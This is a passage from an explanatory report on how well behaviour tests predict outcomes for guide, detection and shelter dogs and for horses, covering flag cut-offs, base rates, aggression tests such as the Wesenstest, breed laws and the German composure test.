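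The charity qualified 816 dogs and withdrew 384 for behaviour. Most of the others left for health reasons or went into breeding. Six of the seven traits were related to the outcome at every age. For example, a dog that scored 10 points higher out of 100 for general anxiety at twelve months had about 30 per cent higher odds of withdrawal. But most successful and unsuccessful dogs had similar scores, so the researchers flagged only the extremes. A red flag marked scores at which failure looked almost certain, a yellow flag marked scores at which failure was more likely than not, and a green flag marked the safest scores. A dog could receive more than one flag.

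| | Withdrawn for behaviour | Qualified | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| Yellow flag | 72 | 68 | 51% |
| Green flag | 12 | 69 | 15% |
| All dogs with either outcome | 384 | 816 | 32% |

The red flags caught only 32 of the 384 failures, or about 8 per cent. (The paper mislabels this figure as the positive predictive value, as the village hall study did.)

Even the 76 per cent is probably too high for new dogs. The researchers chose cut-offs that produced no errors on a first group of 837 dogs. The ten wrong red flags appeared only after they added 548 more dogs, recalculated all the scores and applied the same cut-offs. If all ten were on new dogs, and the correct flags were spread evenly across old and new dogs, a red flag on a new dog was right only about half the time.

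Hunt, England and colleagues (2020), in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*, studied a different questionnaire at the same charity, for the volunteers who raise the puppies. They compared it with the C-BARQ (Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire), a standard 100-question form designed for pet owners. Volunteers answered both when their dogs were eight months old. Among the 261 dogs that later either qualified or failed because of their behaviour, five of the nine trait scores from the charity's questionnaire were related to the outcome, compared with two of the eight C-BARQ scores tested.

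Distractibility, which the C-BARQ does not cover, was the strongest predictor of whether a dog qualified. About 66 per cent of the dogs qualified, but a dog one standard deviation more distractible than average had about a 52 per cent chance.

The two guide dog questionnaires gave different results about which traits matter at eight months. Supervisors' ratings of distractibility had no relation to the outcome in 2017, but volunteers' ratings of it were the best predictor in 2020. Anxiety ratings predicted the outcome in 2017 but not in 2020. Volunteers may be better judges of distractibility because they live with the dog and see every day how it reacts to dropped food. The later study's smaller sample could also have hidden a real effect of anxiety.

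The C-BARQ has done better in larger samples. Duffy and Serpell (2012) collected forms on 7,696 young dogs at five guide and service dog organisations. According to Hare and colleagues, successful dogs had better scores on 27 of 36 behaviours, and pulling hard on the leash was the strongest sign of failure. Predictions from the whole form had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.64 and 0.72. This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful dog gets a better prediction than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. With thousands of dogs, even a small difference between the groups shows up clearly, but at 0.72 the test ranks the wrong dog higher in 28 of every 100 such pairs.

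### Watching dogs work and solve problems

MacLean and Hare tested assistance dogs on problem-solving instead of temperament, using 25 tasks such as following a pointing finger to hidden food. The trainers who decided which dogs would graduate did not know the results. In an exploratory sample of 111 dogs, the best statistical models correctly classified 72 per cent of the dogs left out of the fitting. Predicting that every dog would graduate would have been nearly as accurate, since 68 per cent did.

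The models were much more useful for the most promising dogs. In a new sample of 121 dogs, they were right for 86 per cent of the quarter with the highest predicted chances of success. C-BARQ scores are better at predicting which dogs will fail. According to Hare and colleagues' summary of *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes* (2019), which studied dogs from the same organisation, predictions from these scores were right for 85 to 92 per cent of the dogs with the worst prospects and only 62 to 72 per cent of those with the best. This makes sense because the C-BARQ asks mainly about problem behaviour, and a dog without problems may still lack the ability to do the job.

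Wilsson and Sinn compared ratings of single reactions with ratings of broader traits in about 400 Swedish military shepherds. They classified between 70 and 78 per cent of the dogs correctly, and the two methods differed by less than seven percentage points. Engagement and confidence were the best predictors under both methods, so which traits were rated seems to have mattered more than how they were scored.

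In *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs*, Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2021) tested 60 puppies at Auburn University in Alabama when they were 3, 5 and 11 months old, and again at the end of training. The puppies searched for toys, met startling objects and walked through busy places. Trainers who scored the same puppies live agreed closely, at about 0.9 on most measures. Buyers or the university's own breeding programme eventually chose 28 of the 60.

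Fear predicted the outcome at every age, starting at three months, when puppies that recovered quickly from a fright were more likely to be among the 28 later accepted. Combined scores for eagerness to search and play with the toy never predicted it, probably because the programme breeds for eagerness and nearly every puppy had enough. Of the 32 rejected dogs, 26 still did scent work in the university's laboratory. Eagerness might well matter a great deal in a programme that buys untested dogs from many sources.

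### Machine learning and trainers' notes

Solomon, Shamis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*, used records of 990 dogs at the Israel Guide Dog Center. Before formal training, staff score each dog on a behaviour checklist and write comments. A model that used the checklist and basic facts about the dog reached an AUC of 0.73. Its best accuracy was 68 per cent, the same as predicting that every dog would fail.

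The researchers then had a language model split the comments into short observations and judge whether each was good or bad for guiding. Adding these judgements raised the AUC to 0.83 and accuracy to 76 per cent. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from knowledge that trainers use but the checklist leaves out.

The result is also somewhat circular. The centre uses the same assessment to choose breeding dogs, and the researchers counted breeding dogs as successes, so the model was partly predicting a decision from the notes that informed it.

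More data has not solved the problem. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Amirhosseini and colleagues, who trained models on C-BARQ data from more than 7,500 service dogs and a similar number of guide dogs. The best models reached 80 per cent accuracy for service dogs and 71 per cent for guide dogs. Other teams have put movement sensors on dogs, but much of that work predicts something other than success. One team, for example, trained a network to predict checklist scores from sensor data. That could save trainers time, but the network will also reproduce the mistakes in their scores.

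### What counts as success

Nearly all of these studies define success as qualifying or finding a placement, but they differ on which outcomes count, so the same dog could be a success, a failure or missing from the analysis, depending on the study. Harvey and colleagues left breeding dogs out of their count of successes, while Lazarowski and colleagues and Solomon and colleagues included them. In the Israeli data, a dog that became a service dog counted as a failure, even though it had found useful work.

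The standard for accepting a dog can also change from year to year. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that selection is subjective and depends on supply and demand. When buyers are short of dogs, they may accept one that they would have rejected the year before. The same dog's test scores would then seem to predict rejection in one year and acceptance in the next.

Trainers' opinions can affect both the test scores and the measure of success they are compared with. At Auburn, a senior trainer scored the tests, and staff from the same programme decided that some dogs were too fearful or apathetic to show to buyers. Harvey and colleagues reduced this problem by withholding scores, as did MacLean and Hare, but the opinions behind the scores could still influence decisions. For example, a guide dog supervisor who rated a puppy as anxious may have told colleagues so.

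Only two of the 33 studies that Bray and colleagues list looked at how well dogs performed over the longer term. Hare and colleagues cite a study in which 17 per cent of guide dogs left service for behavioural reasons after qualifying, and such dogs would count as successes in nearly every study described here. A test can therefore predict trainers' decisions well without anyone knowing how well it predicts safe work.

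### Dogs that never get the chance

When staff act on a test's results, they lose some of the evidence about whether the test works. Suppose they test 1,000 young dogs for fear, and we could know how each one would have turned out with full training.

| Test result | Dogs | Would work well | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Middling | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Fearful | 200 | 40 | 20% |

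The staff reject the 200 fearful dogs and train the other 800, of which 560 succeed. In the staff's records, 80 per cent of calm dogs succeed, compared with 60 per cent of middling ones. The much larger gap between calm and fearful dogs is missing because the records cover only the trained dogs. This is the range restriction that may have weakened the results for American military dogs.

Now suppose that the test judges fearful dogs poorly and that 120 of the 200 rejected dogs would have worked well. The staff would be turning away three times as many good dogs, but they couldn't tell from their files, because the records of the other 800 would be exactly the same.

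The remedy is to train some of the dogs that fail the test and see whether they qualify. Harvey and colleagues did this by withholding the scores, and ten dogs with red flags qualified. Trainers' own rejections may also be wrong. *Preliminary Analysis of Collar Sensors for Guide Dog Training* (2024) cites figures showing that, of the dogs retrained after first failing, 53 per cent graduated. Staff presumably chose the more promising dogs for retraining, so the rate for all failed dogs would be lower. Even so, many of the dogs that these studies count as failures might have succeeded with more time.

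A charity can check whether a selection test is too strict by training some of the dogs it would otherwise reject for a few months. It can't check the final examination this way, because that would mean giving a doubtful dog to a blind client. There will therefore always be the least evidence on wrongly rejected dogs for the final examination, the test on which safety most depends.

### Traits that help in one job and hurt in another

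Excitability is the clearest example of a trait whose value depends on the job. In both British questionnaire studies, guide dogs that scored high on excitability were more likely to fail. At Auburn, puppies that were most excited during search tasks at three months were more likely to become detection dogs. In Swedish military shepherds, according to Hare and colleagues, restlessness and difficulty settling down were associated with better results in a suitability test.

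This evidence has weaknesses. The Auburn result only just reached statistical significance, appeared at one age and came from a study that tested many measures. The studies also defined "excitability" differently. The guide dog questionnaires asked about behavior such as jumping up when visitors arrive, while the Auburn trainers rated a puppy's arousal during a search. The Swedish researchers compared their scores with another test, and a dog that passes a test may still do badly at the job. But all three results fit what the jobs require, since a guide dog spends long periods lying quietly and a search dog has to keep hunting.

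MacLean and Hare offer a better comparison because they gave the same 25 tasks to assistance dogs and explosives detection dogs. The successful assistance dogs looked more at a person's face when a task had no solution or when someone interrupted a shared activity. The most successful detection dogs followed human gestures better and had better short-term memory. The researchers found these patterns again in new samples of both kinds of dog, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

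Attention to people seems to help detection dogs only up to a point. Lazarowski and colleagues first found that detection dogs that looked to the handler during an unsolvable task were more likely to be chosen. They later found that dogs that were more engaged with their handler at the end of training were less likely to be chosen. They suggest that the best detection dogs are in the middle, cooperative but able to work alone. A scale on which more attention always earns a higher score would misjudge such dogs, however carefully they were scored.

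Some traits matter in one job and hardly at all in another. *Behavior Differences Between Search-and-Rescue and Pet Dogs* suggests that sensitivity to touch may matter more in guide dogs, which wear a harness and work close to a person. Fear, by contrast, is a disadvantage for dogs in most of the jobs researchers have studied.

A certificate could therefore carry over in part. A detection programme could reasonably consider a guide dog's results for fear of traffic and loud noises. It would learn much less from the dog's overall pass, because the guide dog trainers may have rewarded a calmness and attention to people that would be a drawback in detection work. An assessor who certified dogs for work in general would have to choose a standard for excitability, and any choice would be wrong for some jobs. This is the strongest reason in the animal evidence for naming the job on the certificate.

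### Flags and decisions

A weak predictor can still be worth using if staff choose carefully how to use it. The Israeli model gives each dog a probability of success, and the centre could choose any cutoff. Solomon and colleagues calculated what would have happened with different cutoffs.

| Suitable dogs kept | Unsuitable dogs screened out |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The model could save the centre from training most of the unsuitable dogs if the centre accepted losing one good dog in ten, but it would hardly help if the centre insisted on keeping almost every good dog. A school with more puppies than trainers might accept losing some good dogs, while a school with a long waiting list of clients might not.

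Hunt and colleagues argue that withdrawing unsuitable dogs early improves their welfare because they can go to a home or another job sooner. It also leaves trainers more time for the dogs that remain.

Dropping every red-flagged dog would have gained the British charity Guide Dogs little, if anything. Harvey and colleagues calculate that if the red-flagged dogs that later failed had been removed when they were flagged, the charity would have saved 499 weeks of puppy raising and 258 weeks of formal training. That is roughly the time it takes Guide Dogs to raise and train ten dogs. But ten dogs that qualified had also been red-flagged, and they would have been dropped too.

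Yellow flags are probably more useful, even though they are right only half the time, because Harvey and colleagues would use them to give dogs extra attention and training, as they would the middle band in the village hall test. Lazarowski and colleagues similarly think trainers could use the scores from their own test to decide what a dog should work on, and they do not expect anyone to exclude a dog because of one result.

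Extra help makes the test harder to evaluate. If a flagged dog gets help and qualifies, the flag is recorded as a mistake, even if the dog would have failed without the help. Harvey and colleagues suggest this may explain some of their ten wrong red flags, since those dogs may have had good training for the problems the questionnaire picked up. A charity could test this by giving the extra help to a random half of its flagged dogs and comparing how many in each half qualified.

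## Testing for rare dangerous behaviour

Roughly three in ten dogs in the British guide dog studies failed because of their behaviour, so even a mediocre test had plenty of failures to find. Dogs that seriously hurt people are much rarer, so a test for them can be more accurate than any of the guide dog tests and still be wrong about most of the dogs it flags.

### The same test at different base rates

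Suppose a shelter tests 1,000 dogs, 50 of which (5 per cent) would injure someone if adopted. The test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It flags 40 of the dangerous dogs and passes the other 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe dogs, so only 40 of the 135 flagged dogs, about 30 per cent, are dangerous.

The next table keeps the test the same and changes only how common dangerous dogs are.

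| Dangerous dogs per 1,000 | Dangerous dogs flagged | Safe dogs flagged | Share of flagged dogs that are dangerous | Dangerous dogs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

If 10 dogs in 1,000 are dangerous, the shelter's test would need a specificity above 99 per cent for half of the dogs it flags to be dangerous. A trial on 1,000 dogs would also include only ten dangerous ones, too few to measure the test's sensitivity precisely.

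The test in the 5 per cent example is still informative, because a flagged dog is about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as a dog that passes. But only about 30 per cent of flagged dogs are dangerous, so whether the test is good enough depends on what the staff do with them. A flag would justify a muzzle on walks or a home without small children. If the shelter puts down every flagged dog, however, it kills 95 safe dogs to remove 40 dangerous ones.

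Adding more provocations doesn't solve the problem, because each one can also make a safe dog react. Iversen (2008), in *Ein Aggressionstest bei Berliner Stadthunden*, tested 102 Berlin dogs with 31 test sequences. If each sequence in a test of that length provoked a reaction from one safe dog in 100, and the reactions were independent, about 27 per cent of safe dogs would react at least once. An assessor can require several reactions before failing a dog, but then more dangerous dogs will pass.

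### The argument against shelter tests

Many animal shelters provoke dogs to test for aggression before offering them for adoption, for instance by pulling away a food bowl with a plastic hand. A dog that growls or bites may be put down. Patronek and Bradley (2016) argue in *No better than flipping a coin* that no such test could be accurate enough to justify that decision, even in theory.

Nobody had established the sensitivity and specificity of a shelter test, so researchers used figures for tools that predict who will commit crimes, pooled in a review covering 24,827 people. They also tried 85 per cent for both measures, which they considered wildly optimistic.

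Patronek and Bradley used a base rate of 16 per cent. In an American telephone survey of 391 people who had given up a dog, 46 per cent blamed a problem with the pet, and 35 per cent of those called the problem aggression, which is 16 per cent of all respondents. Three other sources gave between 11 and 15 per cent. Patronek and Bradley think 16 per cent favours the tests, since shelters usually remove the obviously dangerous dogs before testing the rest.

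| Where the accuracy figures come from | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged dogs that would growl, snap or bite problematically at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of violent offending | 92% | 36% | 22% |
| Forecasts of any offending | 41% | 80% | 28% |
| Optimistic assumption | 85% | 85% | 52% |

The results are worse for actual bites. Patronek and Bradley estimate that fewer than 9 per cent of American dogs bite anyone in a given year, and that about 1.3 per cent inflict a bite that leads to a doctor's visit. If a test were as accurate as the violent offending forecasts, 12 per cent of the dogs it flagged would bite someone and 2 per cent would inflict a bite that led to a doctor's visit.

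The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with a coin is misleading. If staff chose dogs by tossing a coin, 16 per cent of the chosen dogs would be a problem, the same as in the whole kennel. Among flagged dogs the figure is 52 per cent, so a flag more than triples the estimated risk. The comparison is fair only in that a flagged dog has about an even chance of being a problem. Those odds matter greatly in a shelter that puts down flagged dogs, because about half of the deaths would be needless.

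Their claim that the result holds for "any plausible combination" of figures is also too strong. Their own paper describes a study in which Planta and De Meester (2007) gave a Dutch aggression test to 330 pet dogs and collected information about the dogs' behaviour at home over at least a year. At one cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 67 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and 83 per cent of its flags were right. More than a quarter of the dogs had already bitten someone, and a high base rate raises the share of flags that are right. But with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 72 per cent of flags would still be right at a base rate of 16 per cent.

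A test is probably less accurate on a stray in a kennel than on a pet standing beside its owner, and Patronek and Bradley are more persuasive on this point. A dog that has just lost its home may growl out of fear that would fade once it settled. They describe dogs that reacted badly to another dog while on a leash and then played happily with other dogs off it.

Both researchers have a stake in the question. Patronek was a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, and Bradley was its employee. The council belongs to Animal Farm Foundation, a charity that opposes restrictions on particular breeds. Anyone can check their calculations, so these ties matter mainly for which figures they chose and how strongly they stated the conclusion.

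In 2019 they and Elizabeth Arps, another employee, reviewed 17 studies of tests that shelters used or might use. The National Canine Research Council's *What is the evidence for reliability and validity of behavior evaluations* summarises the results. Five studies reported how well raters agreed, and three found acceptable agreement. No study checked whether different shelters would get the same results. Six tested whether scores repeated, and only two found any evidence that they did.

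In the review, the average false-positive rate is 35.1 per cent for the dogs studied, most of which were pets, and an estimated 63.8 per cent for typical shelter dogs, a smaller share of which are dangerous. These rates must be the share of flagged dogs that are safe, because the share of safe dogs that a test flags would not change with how common dangerous dogs are. The false-negative rate falls from 25.6 to an estimated 8.5 per cent, because a dog that passes is less likely to be dangerous when fewer dogs in the population are.

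Patronek, Bradley and Arps want shelters to stop using these tests as the "sole determinant of a dog's fate", according to the National Canine Research Council's *Unvalidated, unreliable, and unnecessary*. Many defenders of the tests would accept this demand, which is narrower than the criticism in the page's title.

### Two common tests on dogs with known histories

Researchers can avoid missing outcomes by testing pets whose owners know how they behave. Bennett, Litster and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating behavior assessment instruments to predict aggression in dogs*, did this with two tests common in American shelters, SAFER and a modified Assess-A-Pet. They gave both tests in random order to 67 dogs, and the testers did not know the dogs' histories. Owners had filled in the C-BARQ, and the researchers counted a dog as aggressive if it had at least a moderate score for aggression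 towards strangers, its owner or other dogs.

| | SAFER | Modified Assess-A-Pet |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 73% |
| Specificity | 50% | 59% |
| Flags that would be right at a base rate of 16% | 19% | 25% |

The last row applies Patronek and Bradley's base rate to these results. SAFER's results were close to those of a coin toss, which would flag half of the aggressive dogs and half of the others, and they were statistically compatible with no relation to the dogs' histories. Assess-A-Pet did better. Dogs with an aggressive history had about four times the odds of failing it that other dogs had. But the sample included only about twenty dogs without such a history, so the test's true specificity could be anywhere from 36 to 79 per cent.

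Owners reported that 24 of the dogs had already snapped, bitten or tried to bite. SAFER and Assess-A-Pet each passed six of the 24.

Bennett and colleagues counted how many parts of Assess-A-Pet each dog failed, which would let a shelter choose its own cut-off. A cut-off of two failures gave a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 79 per cent. A cut-off of four flagged none of the dogs without an aggressive history, but only 10 per cent of those with one. The researchers recommend using the scores only alongside a dog's history and staff observations.

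### What happened after adoption

Follow-up studies of adopted dogs rarely include dogs that failed the test, because shelters seldom release them. Patronek and Bradley describe a 2007 study by Christensen and colleagues in which the shelter had put down every dog that failed. Of the dogs that passed, 40.9 per cent lunged, growled, snarled, snapped or bit within 13 months. In a survey of 3,226 owners at veterinary practices, 41 per cent of dogs growled or snarled at people they knew, though that figure includes growling in play. The dogs that passed may therefore have been much like other people's dogs, and nobody can tell whether the dogs that failed would have been worse.

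The best evidence for the tests comes from *Behavioral assessment of aggression towards humans in the domestic dog* (Donaldson, 2010). Among adopted dogs that later came back to a shelter, those that had snapped, whirled or stiffened during the test were more likely to have bitten strangers. Growling and cowering were linked to threats against both strangers and familiar people. Dogs that failed another test were more likely to be put down later by shelters for aggression towards people, though staff who knew a dog had failed may have been quicker to judge it aggressive. That second test did not reliably predict adopters' overall reports of aggression, and its scores were repeatable within a shelter but not between shelters.

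Researchers have followed food guarding more closely than any other behaviour. A dog that growls over its bowl looks like a danger to children, and about half of the shelters in one survey did not offer such dogs for adoption. The Wisconsin Humane Society did, and gave adopters instructions on feeding. Many adopters ignored the instructions and picked up the bowl while the dog was eating, yet few of the dogs still guarded food after three months, and nobody returned a dog for it. The shelter had also given the dogs constant access to food before adoption, which may have cured some of them, so we cannot tell from these results whether the original warning was a false alarm or the treatment worked.

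Results from a New York shelter are more mixed. *Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* (2021) covers 975 dogs, traced through nearly five years of records. Depending on the test, between 0 and 4.1 per cent of the dogs behaved dangerously, although the records left out dogs that the shelter had put down. An earlier study there found that adopters were more likely to return dogs that guarded food severely, by lunging, snapping or biting. They returned mild and moderate guarders no more often than other dogs. Failing only the severe guarders would therefore have been more useful than failing every dog that stiffened or growled.

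That shelter used the results to plan training and handling, and adopters still took the dogs home. Testing is easier to justify when used this way, because a mistaken flag harms a safe dog far less if staff respond by looking for an experienced owner. Even so, dogs that behaved dangerously around food or on meeting another dog waited longer for a home, probably because fewer people could take them. *Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs* also notes that, in adoption studies, tests have predicted sociability and fearfulness somewhat better than food guarding. Matching a nervous dog to a quiet household may therefore rest on firmer evidence than barring a dog from adoption because it growls over food.

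### From listed breeds to tested dogs

Governments have often regulated dangerous dogs by breed. A breed ban is the reverse of class-level approval, because it uses breed as the test and treats every dog of that breed as dangerous. According to *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between 'dangerous dogs' and other domestic dog breeds* (2022), such laws assume that aggression is highly heritable.

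The strongest case for breed-specific laws comes from fatal attacks. *Breed Specific Legislation* (2014), a position paper from the American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior, cites a study of 238 fatal attacks in the United States between 1979 and 1998. More than half reportedly involved pit bull types or Rottweilers, though the breed usually came from press reports. But there were only about 12 fatal attacks a year in a country that had some 52 million dogs in 1991, so even in a breed with many times the average risk, almost all dogs will never kill anyone.

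The German state of Lower Saxony required dogs of certain breeds to take a test, but judged each dog on its own behaviour. Under an early regulation, reproduced in a manual from Landkreis Verden, a district authority, the owner of a bull terrier, an American Staffordshire terrier or a pit bull type needed an exemption permit. To get one, the dog had to pass an official temperament test, the *Wesenstest*. A law of December 2002 kept a breed list and let the authorities demand a permit for any other dog they found excessively aggressive.

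*Wesenstest für Hunde* (2003), from the Niedersächsisches Ministerium für den ländlichen Raum, the state's ministry for rural affairs, describes the test. A specially trained vet examines the dog, which must be at least 15 months old, and gives it a learning and frustration task, partly to detect sedation. The owner then leads it on a leash through 36 situations in about an hour. For example, a jogger runs past and suddenly bolts, a "drunk" in a jacket that smells of alcohol staggers by, someone pushes a pram with a recording of a crying baby, and a stranger threatens the dog with a stick.

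The vet scores each reaction from 1, for no sign of aggression, to 7. A dog that growls while standing still or backing away gets a 2. One that bites or attacks after a warning gets a 5, and one that does so without warning gets a 6, or a 7 if it takes more than ten minutes to calm down. Growling counts as normal communication on this scale, so a dog is not condemned for it as it might be in some shelters. The vet must then judge whether the dog's reactions make it a substantial danger to people.

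AVSAB reports that 95 per cent of 415 dogs from the listed breeds reacted appropriately. Schalke (2024), in *Aggression and Dogs*, compared the listed breeds with golden retrievers whose owners had volunteered them and found no significant difference in inappropriate aggression. Schalke, who helped develop the test, writes that the study contributed to the repeal of Lower Saxony's breed law.

The comparison has weaknesses. Owners who volunteer a retriever probably expect it to behave well, which would make retrievers look better behaved than they are. Owners of listed dogs stood to lose their pets, which gave them good reason to practise for the test. The test also measured how readily dogs became aggressive, not how much damage they could do, and strong dogs can do more. Still, if the test is even roughly accurate, a ban on these breeds would have affected about 19 acceptable dogs for every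 unacceptable one.

Breed lists also harm dogs that are never fairly assessed. Katzurke, Merle and Thöne-Reineke (2020), in *Der Umgang mit gefährlichen Hunden*, report that listed dogs stayed in a Berlin shelter for an average of 448 days in 2016, compared with 148 for other dogs. Among 253 dogs whose owners gave them up for aggression, they found no significant link between breed and having caused an injury. This is weak evidence about which breeds become aggressive, since every dog in the sample already was.

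### How accurate is the Wesenstest?

The ministry's manual describes the test as scientifically "validatable", meaning that it can be validated, not that it has been. In *Evaluation and prediction of agonistic behaviour in the domestic dog*, Schoening (2006), another of the test's developers, compared dogs' reactions in a formal aggression test with their biting histories. Dogs that reacted aggressively to human threats or to play were more likely to have bitten a person, and dogs that reacted aggressively to other dogs were more likely to have bitten a dog. These were three of the six groups of situations that Schoening identified in the main test. The others included noises and accidental contact, so part of a long test may add false alarms without doing much to identify dogs that bite.

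Schoening's evidence concerns bites that had already happened. No published study appears to have tracked how many dogs that passed the Wesenstest went on to bite. Studying the dogs that failed would be harder still, because muzzles, leashes and worried owners would prevent some of the bites.

Swiss authorities have relied on similar tests. The National Canine Research Council's *Evaluating aggressive behavior in dogs* describes a 2008 study by Bräm and colleagues, who put the same 60 dogs through three of them, two of which had legal force. Agreement between the tests, corrected for chance, was only about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because most dogs were friendly on all three tests and the statistic tends to be low when nearly every dog gets the same result. But the tests disagreed about the minority of dogs that raised any concern, and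 those are the only dogs whose owners need the answer.

An aggression test may be more useful to breeders than to licensing officials. Lower Saxony adapted its test from a Dutch one that Netto and Planta developed mainly to keep very aggressive dogs from breeding (*Behavioural testing for aggression in the domestic dog*, 1997). In a survey of 822 Rottweiler owners, van der Borg and van Hagen (*Welke test voor welke doelgroep*, 2018) found fewer reports of fear and aggression in pedigree dogs whose parents had passed a Dutch aggression test than in lookalikes without pedigrees. The two groups probably also differed in upbringing, so the test probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mistakes also matter less in breeding, since a dog wrongly excluded can still live as a pet.

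### A pass in one setting

A dog that passes the Wesenstest has tolerated a good deal of provocation from strangers on one day, on a leash, with its owner beside it and away from its usual training ground. That is reasonable evidence that it won't attack passers-by at the first provocation, though a single pass can't show precisely how rare such attacks would be. It is much weaker evidence of how the dog would treat a visitor who walks into the kitchen while it is eating. Planta and De Meester made the same distinction for the Dutch test. Softpedia's *The Dog Aggression Test Needs Improvement* quotes them as saying that it was valid for aggression towards people other than the owners "outside a territorial context", and that nobody had validated it for a dog on its own territory or with its owners.

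Some passes are not evidence of safe behaviour even in the situation tested, because the dog did not notice the stimulus or had no interest in it. The Lower Saxony manual instructs vets who see no reaction to check whether the dog noticed the stimulus. In the study by Bennett and colleagues, about 85 per cent of the dogs had at least one missing result for the food tests because they did not want to eat, so those tests could not show whether they would guard their food.

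A low base rate can make passing a useless test look meaningful. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 shelter dogs are dangerous, but that the test's provocations are unrelated to whatever provokes the dangerous dogs at home. If the test flags one dog in ten, dangerous or safe, it passes 45 dangerous dogs and 855 safe ones. The shelter could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the dogs it passed never hurt anyone, but the figure would be the same if it had passed all 1,000 without testing them.

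## Testing horses for riding, police and therapy work

A frightened horse usually runs, and a bolting horse weighing half a tonne can kill its rider. Fear reactions are a major cause of accidents between horses and people, according to *Development and consistency of fearfulness in horses from foal to adult* (Winther Christensen, Beblein and Malmkvist, 2020). Most horse tests therefore concentrate on fear.

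### The main tests

In a novel object test, the tester leaves a horse with something unfamiliar and records whether it snorts, keeps away or comes to investigate. Axel-Nilsson (2015), in *The Match Between Horse and Rider*, hung an open umbrella in the middle of an indoor arena and left each horse alone with it for five minutes. A handler then caught the horse and tried up to three times to lead it to within two metres of the umbrella.

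A sudden stimulus test measures how a horse reacts to a surprise. Lansade, Bouissou and Erhard (2008), in *Fearfulness in horses*, opened an umbrella in front of a horse while it was eating. They recorded how far it fled and how long it took to come back and eat under the umbrella. They also placed an unfamiliar surface between the horse and a bucket of food, and timed how long the horse took to step onto the surface.

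Handling tests also involve a person. In one of Axel-Nilsson's tests, a handler led each horse, without speaking to it or urging it on, over a plywood "bridge" that looked and sounded strange. In another, a stranger walked into the horse's box and put a halter on the horse. Axel-Nilsson had to drop the results of this second test because the 17 experienced school horses reacted so similarly.

Horses are herd animals, so some testers also isolate them. Axel-Nilsson left each horse alone for five minutes in an unfamiliar box and recorded behaviour such as walking and neighing. *Dimensions of Temperament Modulate Cue-Controlled Behavior* describes a test in which experimenters led a companion horse out of sight and earshot for 90 seconds. Several horses became too distressed to finish, and the researchers left the whole test out of their analysis. A certifier could not leave it out, because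 buyers most need to know about the horses that panicked.

Novel object tests in horses have no standard procedure, according to *Exploring factors that influence the behavior response to novel object tests*. Some researchers test in riding halls and others in paddocks or the horse's own stable, so scores from different places may not be comparable.

### The German composure test

Germany's equestrian federation and the riding magazine Cavallo turned similar provocations into an examination that any owner can enter, the *Gelassenheitsprüfung* (composure test). The rules are in the Deutsche Reiterliche Vereinigung's *GHP Broschuere 2018* (2018). A horse must complete ten tasks, either led or ridden. Six are compulsory:

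- The handler presents the horse to the judges at a walk and a trot.
- A hidden helper jerks a bunch of balloons up and down above a hedge.
- A helper pushes a rattling wheelbarrow around the horse, or drags a sack of tins along behind it.
- A helper opens an umbrella twice as the horse approaches.
- The horse walks backwards down a marked lane.
- Someone sprays its neck and shoulders with a spray bottle.

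The organiser chooses the other four tasks from a list that includes a waved flag, a tarpaulin on the ground and, for led horses, loading into a trailer. Led horses have five minutes to complete the course and ridden horses have six. A horse may enter the ridden test only if it has earned a grade of 3 or better in the led test. The judges must have no family, training or business ties that could bias them.

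They give a single grade from 1 (best) to 6. In the led test, the top four grades describe the handler as well as the horse.

| Grade | Horse | Handler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely calm | No visible influence |
| 2 | Occasional tiny signs of tension | Barely visible influence |
| 3 | Some tension, but mostly obedient and willing | Slight influence, visible and needed |
| 4 | Clear tension, resists at times | Repeated and sometimes forceful influence |

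Visible help from the handler lowers a horse's grade, but a skilled handler may steady the horse without the judges noticing. In the ridden test, the description of grade 1 even includes a very sensitive rider whose signals to the horse are mostly invisible. The same horse might look much less calm with a rider who could not give those signals.

A horse that earns a grade of 3 or better can get a pass, which lists its results and who presented it each time. The federation tells buyers that the pass documents a high degree of composure over the years. But the pass records only good grades, and owners can enter a horse as often as they like. A horse with a 30 per cent chance of a good grade on each attempt has an 83 per cent chance of earning at least one good grade in five attempts, and a buyer would not see the failures.

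The federation also wants owners to practise the tasks, so a grade reflects training as well as temperament. This is not a problem if the training also helps the horse cope with frightening things it has not practised with, but the rules include no evidence that it does, or that horses with good grades have fewer accidents.

### How long scores last

Lansade and colleagues tested 110 ponies and horses at eight months and again at a year and a half, and 54 of them a third time at two and a half. Reactions to a novel object, an unfamiliar surface and an umbrella were consistent with one another and over time. The researchers concluded that a tester can identify a horse's level of fearfulness as early as eight months.

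Winther Christensen and colleagues followed 25 stallions from five months to three and a half years. Results at one year and three and a half years agreed better than results at five months and one year, although the gap was much longer. The researchers weaned the foals between the first two tests, and some of the foals' fear behaviour changed. Testing after weaning therefore seems more reliable. Results from two tests at the same age correlated at 0.68 for alertness and 0.82 for heart rate.

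Other results are less encouraging. *Quantifying aspects of young horses' temperament* (2001) covers 41 Dutch Warmbloods tested four times between nine and 22 months of age. The horses clearly differed from one another, but the researchers could not show that the differences lasted in the long term. *Living the good life*, a review of research on horse behaviour, describes a study by Safryghin and colleagues that found no consistency in adult horses between a novel object test and a test just before feeding.

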